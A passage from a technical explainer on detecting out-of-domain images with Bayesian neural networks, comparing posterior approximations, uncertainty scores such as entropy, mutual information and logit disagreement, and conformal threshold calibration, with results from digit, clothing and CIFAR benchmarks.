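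**The Laplace approximation** also starts with an ordinary trained network. It centers a normal distribution on the trained weights and sets its width from the curvature of the training loss, so the weights vary least in the directions that most affect the fit. Unlike mean-field inference, it can represent dependence between weights. But for 559,600 weights, the full covariance matrix has about 3 × 10¹¹ entries, which take up 1.25 terabytes at 32-bit precision. KFAC, a common compromise, treats the layers as independent and describes each one with two much smaller matrices.

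A **deep ensemble** is several ordinary networks trained from different random starting points. Each network counts as one sample, so each additional sample requires training another network. The procedure doesn't explicitly sample from the posterior, but the networks usually end up in different modes. Methods in this section that train only once usually explore only one mode.

**Hamiltonian Monte Carlo** treats the weights as the position of a moving particle. It gives the particle a random push, moves it in many small steps using the gradient of the log posterior, then accepts or rejects the new position by a rule that makes the samples follow the posterior. Every step requires computing this gradient over the full training set. *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (Laurent, Aldea and Franchi, 2023) reports that Izmailov and colleagues needed 512 of Google's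 TPU chips to run the method on a 20-layer image classifier in 2021. Needing this much computation makes it more useful as a standard for judging faster methods than as an everyday detector.

Storage needs vary widely. These figures are for the network with 559,600 weights, leaving out biases and dropout rates:

| Method | Numbers stored | To get another sample |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 0.56 million | Switch off a new random set of units |
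| Mean-field | 1.1 million | Draw every weight |
| Latent binary | 1.7 million | Draw every switch and weight |
| Laplace with KFAC | 2.2 million | Draw each layer's weights jointly |
| Ensemble of ten | 5.6 million | Train another network |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, 100 samples | 56 million | Continue the simulation |

### The same Laplace posterior with two kinds of prediction

*Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization* (Immer, Korzepa and Bauer, 2020) showed that detection depends on how a program uses the samples as well as on the distribution they come from. The normal distribution in a Laplace approximation is symmetric, so it can extend into regions that the true posterior rules out. In the paper's simplest example, the data required a curve that rises from 0 to 1, but some samples from the Laplace approximation had a negative slope, which produced a falling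 curve.

Their solution keeps the same weight samples but replaces the network with a linear approximation around its trained weights w*:

f_lin(x, w) = f(x, w*) + J(x)(w − w*)

Here f(x, w*) is the trained network's logits, and J(x) contains the derivative of each logit with respect to each weight. The approximation is linear in the weights but not in the image, so the network can still recognise complicated shapes. Its logits are normally distributed around those of the trained network, so a program can draw them without sampling the weights.

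There is also a theoretical reason for this change. The usual approximation to the curvature drops a term that would be zero if the network were linear in its weights. Immer and colleagues argue that anyone who uses this approximation has already fitted a linearised model, and should therefore predict with that model too.

They tested this on MNIST and FashionMNIST, using each as the out-of-domain set for networks trained on the other, and scored images by predictive entropy. One network had four fully connected hidden layers, and the other had three convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. The table gives the mean AUROC over five training runs. "Damped" refers to an earlier method that often narrows the Laplace distribution before sampling the original network.

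| Training set and network | Ordinary network | Direct sampling | Damped sampling | Linearised network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 0.806 | 0.885 | 0.927 | 0.970 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 0.989 | 0.938 | 0.993 | 0.990 |
| FashionMNIST, fully connected | 0.869 | 0.919 | 0.949 | 0.907 |
| FashionMNIST, convolutional | 0.864 | 0.945 | 0.947 | 0.955 |

Linearisation beat direct sampling in three of the four cases. In the fourth, direct sampling was ahead by 0.012, well within the variation between runs. Damping did about as well as linearisation for detection, and both averaged roughly 0.95 over the four rows. But damping left the fully connected networks with only 93% accuracy on digits and 83% on clothing, compared with 98% and 89% for linearisation.

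Direct sampling also shows that good detection doesn't require good classification. On clothing, it cut the convolutional network's accuracy from 91% to 84% but increased its AUROC from 0.864 to 0.945. The samples made the network less certain about both the clothing and the digits, but the digits still had higher entropy than most of the clothing.

The benefit of linearisation over an ordinary network depended heavily on the architecture. With MNIST as the training set, linearisation improved the fully connected network's AUROC by 0.164 and the convolutional network's by only 0.001.

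When Immer and colleagues replaced KFAC with an approximation that treats the weights as independent, the AUROC of the linearised fully connected network trained on MNIST fell from 0.970 to 0.913. For the same architecture trained on images of clothing, the change made almost no difference.

### Other comparisons on digits and clothing

*BALI* treats each layer as a separate Bayesian linear regression, which has an exact solution when the desired outputs are known. Only the last layer of a classifier has labels, so the method constructs targets for every layer by moving the layer's current outputs a small step in the direction that would improve the final prediction. The regression then gives a joint normal distribution for all the weights in that layer.

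Kurle and colleagues compared BALI with dropout at a rate of 0.1, using networks with two hidden layers of 256 units and predictive entropy as the score. When they trained on MNIST, BALI separated digits from clothing almost perfectly and clearly outperformed dropout, but the two methods performed about equally when trained on FashionMNIST. Both had 98.6% accuracy on MNIST, so BALI's advantage there probably doesn't come from classifying more accurately. They plotted the results as curves without giving AUROC values, which makes them hard to compare with other experiments.

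Uppal and colleagues model dependence among all the classifier's weights. They train a second network, the generator, to turn random noise into a complete set of weights. This is called implicit variational inference because the resulting distribution is easy to sample but has no formula for its density. The ELBO includes a term that depends on this density, so they add a little noise to the generator's output and approximate the term by linearising the generator. The generator had about 610,000 parameters for a classifier with about 44,000.

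They trained on MNIST and averaged the results over three out-of-domain datasets: FashionMNIST, handwritten Japanese characters and a further set of handwritten characters.

| Method | Mean top probability on out-of-domain images | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 72.1% | 0.963 |
| Mean-field | 69.2% | 0.965 |
| Laplace on the last layer only | 67.4% | 0.967 |
| Ensemble of five | 63.1% | 0.975 |
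| Implicit | 55.0% | 0.979 |

The implicit method's mean top probability on out-of-domain images was 17 percentage points below the ordinary network's, but its detection AUROC was only 0.016 higher. Mean-field inference barely improved on the ordinary network. Training took 12.3 minutes for the implicit method and 3.1 minutes for one ordinary network, so an ensemble of five ordinary networks would take about 15 minutes. The ensemble is a strong competitor because its training time is similar and its AUROC is only 0.004 lower than the implicit method's.

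Laurent and colleagues tested whether it helps to combine samples from several modes. They trained a tiny network with 392 parameters on MNIST and used FashionMNIST as the out-of-domain set. They applied each method first to one trained network and then to ten trained independently. One of the methods, SWAG, fits a normal distribution to the weights that an ordinary training run passes through in its later stages. The table shows FPR95, for which lower values are better:

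| Method | One trained network | Ten trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 98.6% | 78.2% |
| Mean-field | 93.7% | 27.2% |
| Laplace | 74.6% | 32.1% |
| SWAG | 68.6% | 24.6% |
| Plain ensemble | – | 12.8% |

Every method improved with ten networks, and the plain ensemble, which does no sampling around its members, did best. Mean-field improved because its samples' predictions differed more. With one trained network, the predictions were nearly identical, and their mutual information averaged 0.001 on both digits and clothing. With ten, it rose to 0.21 on digits and 0.52 on clothing.

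These rankings may not hold for larger networks. They also depend on the measure. Dropout on a single network had the second-worst accuracy in the table and the worst FPR95, but a slightly higher area under the precision-recall curve than the ensemble. Laurent and colleagues see a strong link between approximating the posterior well and detecting well. However, they estimated the posterior by training 1,000 networks independently, and an ensemble is built the same way, so it was bound to score well as an approximation.

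### How many samples to draw

The standard error of a class probability averaged over R sampled networks is at most 0.5/√R, because a value between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 1/4. For 10 samples, this bound is 0.16. The standard error reaches the bound when half of the networks give the class a probability of 1 and the other half give it 0. If the probabilities have a standard deviation of only 0.05 across networks, the standard error with 10 samples is 0.016.

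The error is therefore largest on the images that a detector is meant to find. Suppose 80% of the networks in the approximate posterior confidently classify an image of trousers as a 1, and the rest confidently classify it as another digit. If we sample ten networks, the chance that they all classify it as a 1, and so show no disagreement, is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. With 100 samples, the chance is negligible.

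Too few samples also make predictive entropy too low on average. A single sample gives the entropy of one network's prediction, which can't reflect disagreement between networks, and two sampled networks may happen to agree. A small sample can also happen to be more divided than the full posterior, but these errors don't cancel out because entropy is concave. Shifting probability towards one class lowers entropy by more than an equal shift in the opposite direction raises it. By Jensen's inequality, the average entropy of the estimates can't exceed the entropy of the true average prediction.

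The table gives the expected entropy in two extreme cases where every sampled network is completely certain. In the first, the networks are evenly divided between two classes, and in the second, between all ten:

| Samples | Maximum standard error | Expected entropy, two classes | Expected entropy, ten classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.58 | 1.35 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 1.77 |
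| 100 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 2.26 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.69 | 2.30 |

For large R, the shortfall in these cases is about (K − 1) / (2R), where K is the number of classes the networks are split among. There is no shortfall when all networks give the same prediction, even if that prediction is uncertain. A small sample therefore narrows the entropy gap between garments and digits, because it lowers the entropy of garments on which the networks disagree and barely changes that of digits on which they agree.

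Mutual information has the same bias because it is the predictive entropy minus the average entropy of the individual networks, and the estimate of that average is unbiased for any number of samples.

The number of samples can limit predictive entropy, which matters when comparing a small ensemble with a BNN. If five networks are each completely certain, their predictive entropy can't exceed ln 5, or 1.61, however much they disagree. A BNN with 100 samples can get close to 2.30 on the same image. To find out whether the posterior or the number of samples explains a difference in AUROC, one can recompute the BNN's score with only five samples.

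## Turning the sampled predictions into one score

Sampling 100 networks for one image produces 100 class distributions, or 1,000 probabilities. A detector has to reduce these to a single number before it can rank images, and every way of doing this loses some information. The choice of score affects how well the detector works. In Raina and Schmah's largest experiment on digits and clothing, five scores for the same BNN had AUROCs ranging from 0.916 to 0.982.

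### Scores based on probabilities

Let p_r(k) be the probability that sampled network r gives to class k, and let p̄(k) be the average of these probabilities over all R networks. The simplest score is the highest averaged probability:

max_k p̄(k)

A low probability for the most likely class suggests an out-of-domain image. Hubin and Storvik's doubt option uses this probability as its score. The score ignores how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. For example, a prediction that gives 0.5 to the digit 4 and 0.5 to 9 gets the same score as one that gives 0.5 to 4 and splits the rest evenly among the other nine digits.

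Predictive entropy uses all ten averaged probabilities:

H(p̄) = −[p̄(0) ln p̄(0) + … + p̄(9) ln p̄(9)]

The predictive entropy is 0.69 for the first of those predictions and 1.79 for the second. It depends only on the averaged probabilities, so it doesn't measure whether the networks agree.

Mutual information subtracts the average entropy of the individual networks:

I = H(p̄) − (1/R) [H(p₁) + … + H(p_R)]

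This equals the average KL divergence between each network's class distribution and the averaged one. It is zero when all the networks give the same distribution and increases as their distributions move apart. *Logit Disagreement* (Raina, 2025) also describes it as how much learning the image's label would be expected to change the posterior. If all the networks give the same distribution, the label provides no evidence for one network over another, so the posterior stays the same.

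An example with two classes, 4 and 9, shows how the scores differ:

| Sampled predictions for (4, 9) | Predictive entropy | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| All give (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Half give (0.9, 0.1), half give (0.1, 0.9) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| Half give (1, 0), half give (0, 1) | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |

The first row is the ambiguous digit from the opening section, and the last row is the sneaker on which the networks disagree. Predictive entropy and the highest averaged probability are the same in all three rows, so only mutual information distinguishes the images.

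Mutual information can also separate cases that look identical in a chart of vote shares and averaged probabilities. If 60 networks are certain of class 3 and 40 are certain of class 8, the mutual information is 0.67. If 60 networks give class 3 a probability of 0.7, the other 40 give it 0.45, and class 8 gets the rest, the mutual information is only 0.03.

However, mutual information does not measure uncertainty that the networks share. If every sampled network gives an image of a garment a probability of 0.1 for each digit, the predictive entropy is at its maximum of 2.30, but the mutual information is 0, the same as for a perfectly clear digit.

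Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, question whether average entropy and mutual information are appropriate measures of the two kinds of uncertainty. Suppose the networks' probabilities for class 4 are spread evenly from 0 to 1, which seems a reasonable picture of complete ignorance about the right model. The mutual information is then only 0.19, oddly lower than the 0.69 when half the networks are certain of one class and half are certain of the other.

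### What the softmax function hides

The softmax function depends only on the differences between logits. Suppose a digit network gives one image a logit of 12 for class 3 and 2 for every other class, and gives a second image 4 for class 3 and −6 for every other class. Class 3 gets a probability of 0.9996 for both images. If the network usually gives real 3s a logit of about 12, the second image is unusual, but no score based on probabilities can detect this.

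The softmax function also shrinks differences between networks that are all confident in the same class. Suppose one sampled network gives class 3 a logit of 8, another gives it 16, and both give every other class 0. Their probabilities for class 3 are 0.997 and 0.999999, so the mutual information is only about 0.001, even though one logit is twice the other.

Raina and Schmah therefore tested scores based on the expected logits, which are the averages of each class's logit over the sampled networks:

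z̄(k) = (1/R) [z₁(k) + … + z_R(k)]

The maximum expected logit is the largest of these ten values, and a low maximum suggests an out-of-domain image. The maximum is 12 for the first image above and 4 for the second.

The maximum expected logit reflects disagreement only indirectly. If half the networks give class 4 a logit of 10 and class 9 a logit of 0, and the other half do the reverse, both expected logits are 5, so disagreement has reduced the maximum from 10 to 5. But an ambiguous digit for which every network gives both classes a logit of 5 has the same score. Like predictive entropy, this score can't distinguish disagreement from shared ambiguity.

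### Distances between logit vectors

The maximum expected logit also ignores the other nine values. In one of Raina and Schmah's examples, the network classified an image of a garment as a 2. The image's logit for 2 was fairly typical of real 2s, but its logits for 0 and 8 were more unusual. A score that uses all ten values can detect such combinations.

Their nearest-neighbour score does this by comparing the image's expected logit vector with those of the training images:

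d(x) = the Euclidean distance from z̄(x) to its k-th nearest training vector

The score uses k = 5 for digits. A large distance suggests that the combination of logits is unlike anything in the training set. Disagreement between the sampled networks affects the score only where it changes the average, and the score doesn't use the training labels.

A second version, which they call kNN+, adds information about the classes. It measures the distance d_c(x) to the k-th nearest training vector within each class c, then computes:

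d(x) + (smallest d_c) − (average of the other nine d_c)

Suppose a clear 7 has a distance of 2 both overall and within its own class, and an average distance of 12 to the other classes. Its score is 2 + 2 − 12 = −8. A garment that lies between several classes might have an overall distance of 5, a smallest class distance of 6 and an average distance of 9 to the rest, which gives a score of 2. The score is high for images far from all the training images, but also for images about equally close to several classes, so an ambiguous digit can score high too.

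Raina and Schmah found that simple scores based on the average logits worked much better than a distance that compares the full sets of sampled logits, even though the purpose of a BNN is to provide a distribution. The distance had trouble separating digits from out-of-domain images.

### Logit disagreement

Raina's *Logit Disagreement* keeps the idea behind mutual information but measures the disagreement before the softmax function is applied. The method first finds the class ŷ with the highest averaged probability, then records the logit that each sampled network gives to that class. It replaces any logit that isn't positive with a tiny positive number, such as 10⁻¹⁵, and divides each result by their total:

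η_r = z_r(ŷ) / [z₁(ŷ) + … + z_R(ŷ)]

The disagreement score is then:

D = 1 / (η₁² + … + η_R²)

Despite its name, this score is highest when the networks agree. It equals R if all the logits are the same and approaches 1 if one network's logit is much larger than the others. A low value therefore suggests an out-of-domain image. For the two networks with logits of 8 and 16, the weights are 1/3 and 2/3, and D is 1.8 out of a possible 2.

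The formula comes from earlier work on Bayesian variational autoencoders, where it uses likelihoods instead of logits. By Bayes' theorem, adding the image to the training data with the label ŷ would multiply each network's posterior probability by p_r(ŷ)/p̄(ŷ). When the networks agree, every ratio is 1 and the posterior stays the same. Disagreement shifts the posterior towards some of the networks, and D measures how many would effectively remain.

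That justification doesn't apply exactly to logits. Adding 100 to every logit leaves all the predictions unchanged, but it turns 8 and 16 into 108 and 116 and raises D from 1.8 to almost 2. The score also uses only one class's logit from each network, so if a network predicts a different class, the score doesn't depend on which one.

Raina tested two variants, one using the entropy of the weights η_r and the other using the standard deviation of the logarithms of the logits. The second can be sensitive to the value that replaces negative logits. If 499 networks give a logit of 10 and one gives a negative logit, the standard deviation is 1.65, even though nearly all the networks agree. Raina found that negative logits were rare for both digits and out-of-domain images, which may be why the three versions performed almost identically.

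### The case against predictive entropy

*On Pitfalls in OoD Detection* (Kirsch, Mukhoti and colleagues, 2021) argues that predictive entropy is inappropriate for detecting out-of-domain images because ambiguous in-domain images also have high entropy and so are mistaken for out-of-domain ones. The problem is hard to see on benchmarks with few ambiguous images, such as MNIST.

In Mukhoti and colleagues' toy problem with five networks, predictive entropy was high both where the training data were ambiguous and in the gap where there were no training data, while mutual information was high only in the gap.

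A single ordinary network can also be more confident about an out-of-domain image than about an ambiguous digit. Suppose a sneaker and an ambiguous digit have the same predictive entropy, but the sneaker has higher mutual information. The average entropy of the individual networks must then be lower for the sneaker, so at least one network must have lower entropy on the sneaker than on the digit. In the earlier two-class example, every network has an entropy of 0 on the sneaker and 0.693 on the digit, so anyone who trained just one of them would flag the digit instead of the sneaker.

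Mukhoti and colleagues tested entropy on Dirty-MNIST, their mix of ordinary and ambiguous digit images. To make the ambiguous images, they trained a variational autoencoder on MNIST. This network compresses images into short codes and reconstructs the images from them. They mixed the codes of two different digits and decoded the result into an image that could plausibly be either digit. They then gave each ambiguous image several labels, drawn at random from the predicted probabilities of an ensemble of digit classifiers. They made 60,000 ambiguous images for training and 10,000 for testing, and combined them with the same numbers of ordinary MNIST digits.

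They trained three ordinary networks on this mixture and used FashionMNIST as the out-of-domain set. The table gives the AUROC for two scores:

| Network | Entropy | Feature density |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.842 | 0.714 |
| VGG-16 | 0.840 | 0.890 |
| ResNet-18 with spectral normalisation | 0.830 | 0.999 |

Feature density measures how common an image's internal features are among the training images. The method fits one normal distribution per class to the outputs of the last convolutional layer, and a low density suggests an out-of-domain image. Spectral normalisation limits how much a layer can enlarge the differences between its inputs. The density score separated the two sets almost perfectly with the third network but was worse than entropy with LeNet, so it can't reliably replace entropy for every architecture.

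Half of the in-domain test images are clean digits and half are ambiguous, so the overall AUROC for entropy is the average of its AUROCs for garments against clean digits and garments against ambiguous digits. If entropy ranked garments above clean digits every time, an overall AUROC of 0.84 would mean that it ranked a garment above an ambiguous digit only 68% of the time.

This is good evidence against using the entropy of a single network on ambiguous data. It is weaker evidence about BNNs, because Mukhoti and colleagues used ordinary networks and their table doesn't include mutual information. The design may also favour mutual information, because they removed meaningless images by discarding decoded images on which the ensemble had high mutual information. The remaining ambiguous digits were therefore ones on which networks tended to agree. They trained new classifiers for the test, but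 these were trained on similar digits and may well agree on the same images.

A separate experiment compared the scores directly on a different task, choosing which images to label. The pool contained 1,000 ordinary digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones. The program started with 20 labelled digits and repeatedly added the five images with the highest scores. Feature density and an ensemble's mutual information worked best. The ensemble's predictive entropy did worse than feature density, and the gap widened as the training set grew. A good score for this task should be low for ambiguous images, because the network learns little from their labels. Detection also requires distinguishing ambiguity from unfamiliarity, so the result is relevant, although the experiment didn't measure detection directly.

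### Why entropy often does as well or better

Researchers don't agree on which score to use. *Bayesian OOD detection with aleatoric uncertainty and outlier exposure* (2021) notes that some papers explicitly reject aleatoric uncertainty for detection, while others implicitly include it by using predictive entropy. In a selection of ten papers, Mukhoti and colleagues found only two that had tried mutual information with ensembles.

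Their own results on colour photographs don't consistently favour mutual information. They trained ensembles of five networks on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes, and tested them on other image collections. Across five architectures, predictive entropy had the higher AUROC in 15 of 25 comparisons and mutual information in the other 10, but the difference was less than 0.01 in 18 of the 25. Entropy had the higher AUROC in 11 of the 15 comparisons with CIFAR-10 as the training set and in 4 of the 10 with CIFAR-100.

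In a harder test with ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, mutual information had a higher AUROC than the other score for all three architectures, by 0.04 to 0.06. But its best AUROC was only 0.58, so neither score was of much practical use there.

Mukhoti and colleagues explain why predictive entropy can work better than mutual information on clean datasets. Predictive entropy is mutual information plus the average entropy of the individual networks. That average is close to zero for clean digits but may be high for garments, because each network may be uncertain about them. If so, adding it increases the gap between garments and digits.

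A few invented images show how adding one ambiguous digit can reverse the ranking:

| Image | Average entropy | Mutual information | Predictive entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear 7 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Slanted 1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Digit between 4 and 9 | 0.68 | 0.01 | 0.69 |
| Coat | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| Sneaker | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Without the ambiguous digit, predictive entropy separates the garments from the digits perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. Mutual information has an AUROC of 0.75 because the slanted 1 scores higher than the coat. Adding the ambiguous digit, with the same networks and garments, lowers the AUROC of predictive entropy to 0.67 and raises that of mutual information to 0.83.

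The better score therefore depends on the images the detector will receive in normal use. Testing MNIST against FashionMNIST is a poor guide for choosing a score. A network that classifies clothing is a more realistic case because it has to distinguish shirts from similar pullovers.

Neither score helps when every sampled network makes the same confident mistake, because both are then close to zero. This is partly why Li and colleagues argue that representing epistemic uncertainty doesn't solve the basic problem with using a classifier as a detector.

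### Nine scores on small training sets

Raina and Schmah compared four scores for ordinary networks with five for BNNs. They trained both kinds of network on 500, 1,000 or 5,000 MNIST digits, holding back a fifth of the digits for validation. Both used LeNet-5, a small convolutional architecture. They trained the BNN by mean-field variational inference, with a prior that combined a narrow and a wide normal distribution, and drew 500 networks from the trained BNN for each prediction.

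They used four out-of-domain datasets: FashionMNIST, Omniglot (handwritten characters from 50 alphabets), KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters) and notMNIST (letters in various fonts). Each test used 5,000 digits and 5,000 out-of-domain images. The table gives the AUROC after training on 5,000 digits:

| Network and score | FashionMNIST | Omniglot | KMNIST | notMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, entropy | 0.793 | 0.717 | 0.840 | 0.825 |
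| Ordinary, maximum logit | 0.834 | 0.592 | 0.829 | 0.790 |
| Ordinary, nearest neighbour | 0.892 | 0.986 | 0.893 | 0.919 |
| Ordinary, kNN+ | 0.953 | 0.973 | 0.929 | 0.906 |
| BNN, predictive entropy | 0.942 | 0.999 | 0.951 | 0.932 |
| BNN, mutual information | 0.938 | 0.995 | 0.951 | 0.929 |
| BNN, maximum expected logit | 0.982 | 1.000 | 0.945 | 0.929 |
| BNN, nearest neighbour | 0.916 | 0.952 | 0.922 | 0.909 |
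| BNN, kNN+ | 0.979 | 0.977 | 0.957 | 0.944 |

For the BNN, the maximum expected logit and kNN+ had the same average AUROC, 0.964, but their average FPR95 was 14% and 11%, respectively. On FashionMNIST, both of these logit-based scores had an FPR95 of about 8%, compared with 21% for predictive entropy and mutual information.

Predictive entropy and mutual information performed almost equally well. Across all three training sizes and four datasets, predictive entropy did better in ten of the twelve comparisons and tied in one. Mutual information did much better in the remaining comparison, KMNIST with 500 training digits, with 0.861 against 0.753.

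The BNN's advantage over an ordinary network was largest for scores based on entropy or the maximum logit. With the plain nearest-neighbour score, the ordinary network did better on Omniglot and notMNIST at every training size. An ordinary network with kNN+ did almost as well as the BNN with entropy on most of the datasets, and slightly better on FashionMNIST.

### When an ordinary network ranks images backwards

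With 500 training digits, the ordinary network performed far below chance on Omniglot because it was systematically more confident on the unfamiliar characters than on digits. The AUROC was 0.145 for its entropy and 0.056 for its maximum logit. The second figure means that when an Omniglot character was paired with a digit, the character had the higher maximum logit about 94% of the time.

The same network's logits still contained the information needed to detect the Omniglot characters, since the nearest-neighbour score had an AUROC of 0.991. The logits for these characters were large, but in combinations unlike those of the training digits. The BNN did not have this problem. Its predictive entropy also had an AUROC of 0.991, and its maximum expected logit had an AUROC of 0.999.

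With 1,000 training digits, the AUROC of the ordinary network's entropy jumped to 0.858, then fell to 0.717 with 5,000. More training data does not normally make detection worse, so this may partly reflect random variation between training runs. Raina and Schmah report how results vary between out-of-domain datasets but not between repeated runs, so small differences in their tables are hard to interpret.

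### How much of the gain is Bayesian

As noted earlier, part of the gain may come from the BNN's higher accuracy. The table compares accuracy on digits with the AUROC on FashionMNIST:

| Training digits | Accuracy, ordinary / BNN | Ordinary entropy | BNN predictive entropy | BNN mutual information | BNN maximum expected logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 84.2% / 92.6% | 0.524 | 0.831 | 0.816 | 0.917 |
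| 1,000 | 88.3% / 95.2% | 0.680 | 0.846 | 0.840 | 0.949 |
| 5,000 | 97.0% / 97.9% | 0.793 | 0.942 | 0.938 | 0.982 |

A network that misclassifies 16% of digits after training on 500 is likely to be uncertain about many of them, which makes garments harder to pick out. The comparison with 5,000 training digits is more convincing because the accuracies differ by less than one percentage point, yet the AUROC of the BNN's predictive entropy is still 0.149 higher. A stronger ordinary network might reduce this gap. Immer and colleagues' convolutional network had an AUROC of 0.989 without Bayesian averaging, although it trained on the full MNIST training set.

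The BNN also wasn't a standard approximation to the posterior. During training, Raina and Schmah multiplied the KL term in the ELBO by 0.1, which reduces the influence of the prior. This has the same effect as counting every training digit ten times. For a weight with a normal prior of standard deviation s and average curvature h, the fitted variance changes from 1/(1/s² + h) to:

σ² = 1 / (1/s² + 10h)

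The standard deviation of a weight that strongly affects the training labels therefore shrinks by a factor of up to about 3.2, while a weight that barely affects them has an h near 0 and keeps almost all of its variation. This could help detection if garment predictions depend more on the weights that keep their variation than digit predictions do, because the networks would then agree more on digits while still differing on garments. The results support this training recipe, but they don't show how well the exact posterior would perform.

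The Bayesian advantage was much smaller on CIFAR-10. Raina and Schmah trained on 5,000 photographs, starting from networks pretrained on ImageNet. The BNN used the pretrained weights to set its prior. The table gives the average AUROC over four out-of-domain datasets: house numbers, CIFAR-100, scenes and textures.

| Score | Ordinary network | BNN |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.905 | 0.912 |
| Mutual information | – | 0.687 |
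| Maximum logit | 0.907 | 0.926 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.818 | 0.813 |
| kNN+ | 0.903 | 0.909 |

The largest gain from the BNN was 0.019. Mutual information did far worse than the ordinary network's entropy, with an AUROC of only 0.564 on the texture images. Raina and Schmah suggest that the simple normal prior couldn't represent epistemic uncertainty well enough, whereas the mixture prior in the digit experiments could.

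### Logit disagreement in practice

Raina's *Logit Disagreement* gives some reason to doubt that explanation. There, the digit network had a simple normal prior and mutual information still did well, although it trained on most of MNIST instead of a small sample. Raina used LeNet-5 again, with the KL term multiplied by 0.1 and 500 sampled networks. The AUROCs were:

| Out-of-domain images | Predictive entropy | Mutual information | Logit disagreement |
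|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 0.988 | 0.958 | 0.981 |
| Omniglot | 0.998 | 0.960 | 0.994 |
| KMNIST | 0.973 | 0.973 | 0.978 |
| notMNIST | 0.960 | 0.954 | 0.959 |

Logit disagreement beat mutual information on all four datasets but beat predictive entropy only on KMNIST. The differences were larger at a fixed threshold. When the threshold wrongly flagged 5% of digits, mutual information missed 29% of the garments, logit disagreement 9% and predictive entropy 6%. Raina attributes the poor result for mutual information to the long tail of its distribution.

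On CIFAR-10, logit disagreement had a clearer advantage. At the same 5% false alarm rate, it missed 16% of the house numbers, compared with 22% for predictive entropy. It also missed fewer images in the other three out-of-domain datasets, although its AUROC on CIFAR-100 was slightly lower.

But before making predictions with the CIFAR-10 network, Raina had to manually multiply the standard deviations of the last layer's weights by 100 to make the samples vary more. Mutual information then had an AUROC of at least 0.898 on every dataset, far above its average of 0.687 in Raina and Schmah's experiment. This suggests that mutual information may have failed in the earlier experiment because the approximate posterior was too narrow, and not only because of the shape of the prior. However, the two experiments also used different networks and amounts of data, so comparing them doesn't isolate the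 cause.

Raina uses Dirty-MNIST to motivate logit disagreement but tests it only on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where predictive entropy is already a strong score. Dirty-MNIST would be a better test of whether logit disagreement avoids false alarms on ambiguous digits.

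## Setting the threshold and counting the errors

A score only ranks images, so a user needs a threshold above which the detector flags an image as out-of-domain. Users rarely have a representative sample of the out-of-domain images they will meet, but they do have in-domain images. They therefore usually decide what share of in-domain images the detector may wrongly flag, then choose the threshold that produces that share.

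### Calibrating on held-out digits

Take a score such as predictive entropy, where a high value suggests an out-of-domain image. The user scores n held-out digits (the calibration set) and chooses an acceptable false alarm rate α. The threshold is then:

C = the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest calibration score

The brackets mean rounding up. With 999 digits and α = 0.05, C is the 950th smallest score. A new digit from the same source is equally likely to have any of the 1,000 ranks in the combined list, and it scores above C only if it ranks in the top 50, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) uses this rule, which comes from conformal prediction, a branch of statistics.

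The rule works for any network and any score, however poor the approximate posterior, but it requires the calibration digits and the new digit to be exchangeable, meaning that swapping them would not change any probabilities. Training digits fail this condition because the network has fitted their labels and is usually more certain about them. A threshold based on them would be too low and flag more than 5% of new digits. Validation images can cause a milder version of the same problem. Raina and Schmah used validation accuracy to choose which weights to keep, so a strict guarantee for their network would need another set of digits.

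Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, express the same comparison as a p-value:

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the score of x) / (n + 1)

The detector flags the image if p(x) is at most α. For any network, a p-value of 0.01 means that very few calibration digits scored as high as the image, whereas an entropy of 1.2 may be high for one network and ordinary for another. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) presents nonconform, a software package that converts scores to p-values in this way. According to the paper, most detection systems leave users to choose thresholds by rules of thumb.

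### How far one calibration set can be off

The 5% is an average over all the calibration sets a user might have drawn, but each user has only one. Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, draw attention to how much the true false alarm rate varies between calibration sets. It follows a known distribution:

true false alarm rate ~ Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ), where ℓ is α(n + 1) rounded down

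For α = 0.05, the standard deviation of the false alarm rate is 2.2 percentage points with 99 calibration digits, 0.7 with 999 and 0.2 with 9,999. Novello and colleagues checked the formula on more than 530,000 photographs of house numbers, split into 53 calibration sets of 10,000. The false alarm rates closely matched the predicted distribution.

With 999 digits, nearly half of all calibration sets give a true rate above 5%. Bates and colleagues therefore offer a stronger guarantee, under which the rate stays within the limit for at least a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%. This requires a stricter threshold, which *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) finds by searching with the same beta distribution. For 999 digits, a 5% limit and 90% confidence, the threshold moves from the 950th to the 959th smallest score, which lowers the average false alarm rate to 4.1%.

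### The same false alarm rate with different miss rates

This calculation uses no out-of-domain images, so the guarantee doesn't cover them. A detector that flagged 5% of all images at random would satisfy the guarantee and still miss 95% of garments.

Real detectors do better, but by varying amounts. In Raina's experiment, with the threshold set to flag 5% of digits, predictive entropy missed 0.5% of Omniglot characters, 6% of garments, 16% of the Japanese characters in KMNIST and 22% of the typeset letters in notMNIST. For a network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, the miss rate on CIFAR-100 images was 51% at the same false alarm rate. A user could not have predicted these miss rates from the calibration scores.

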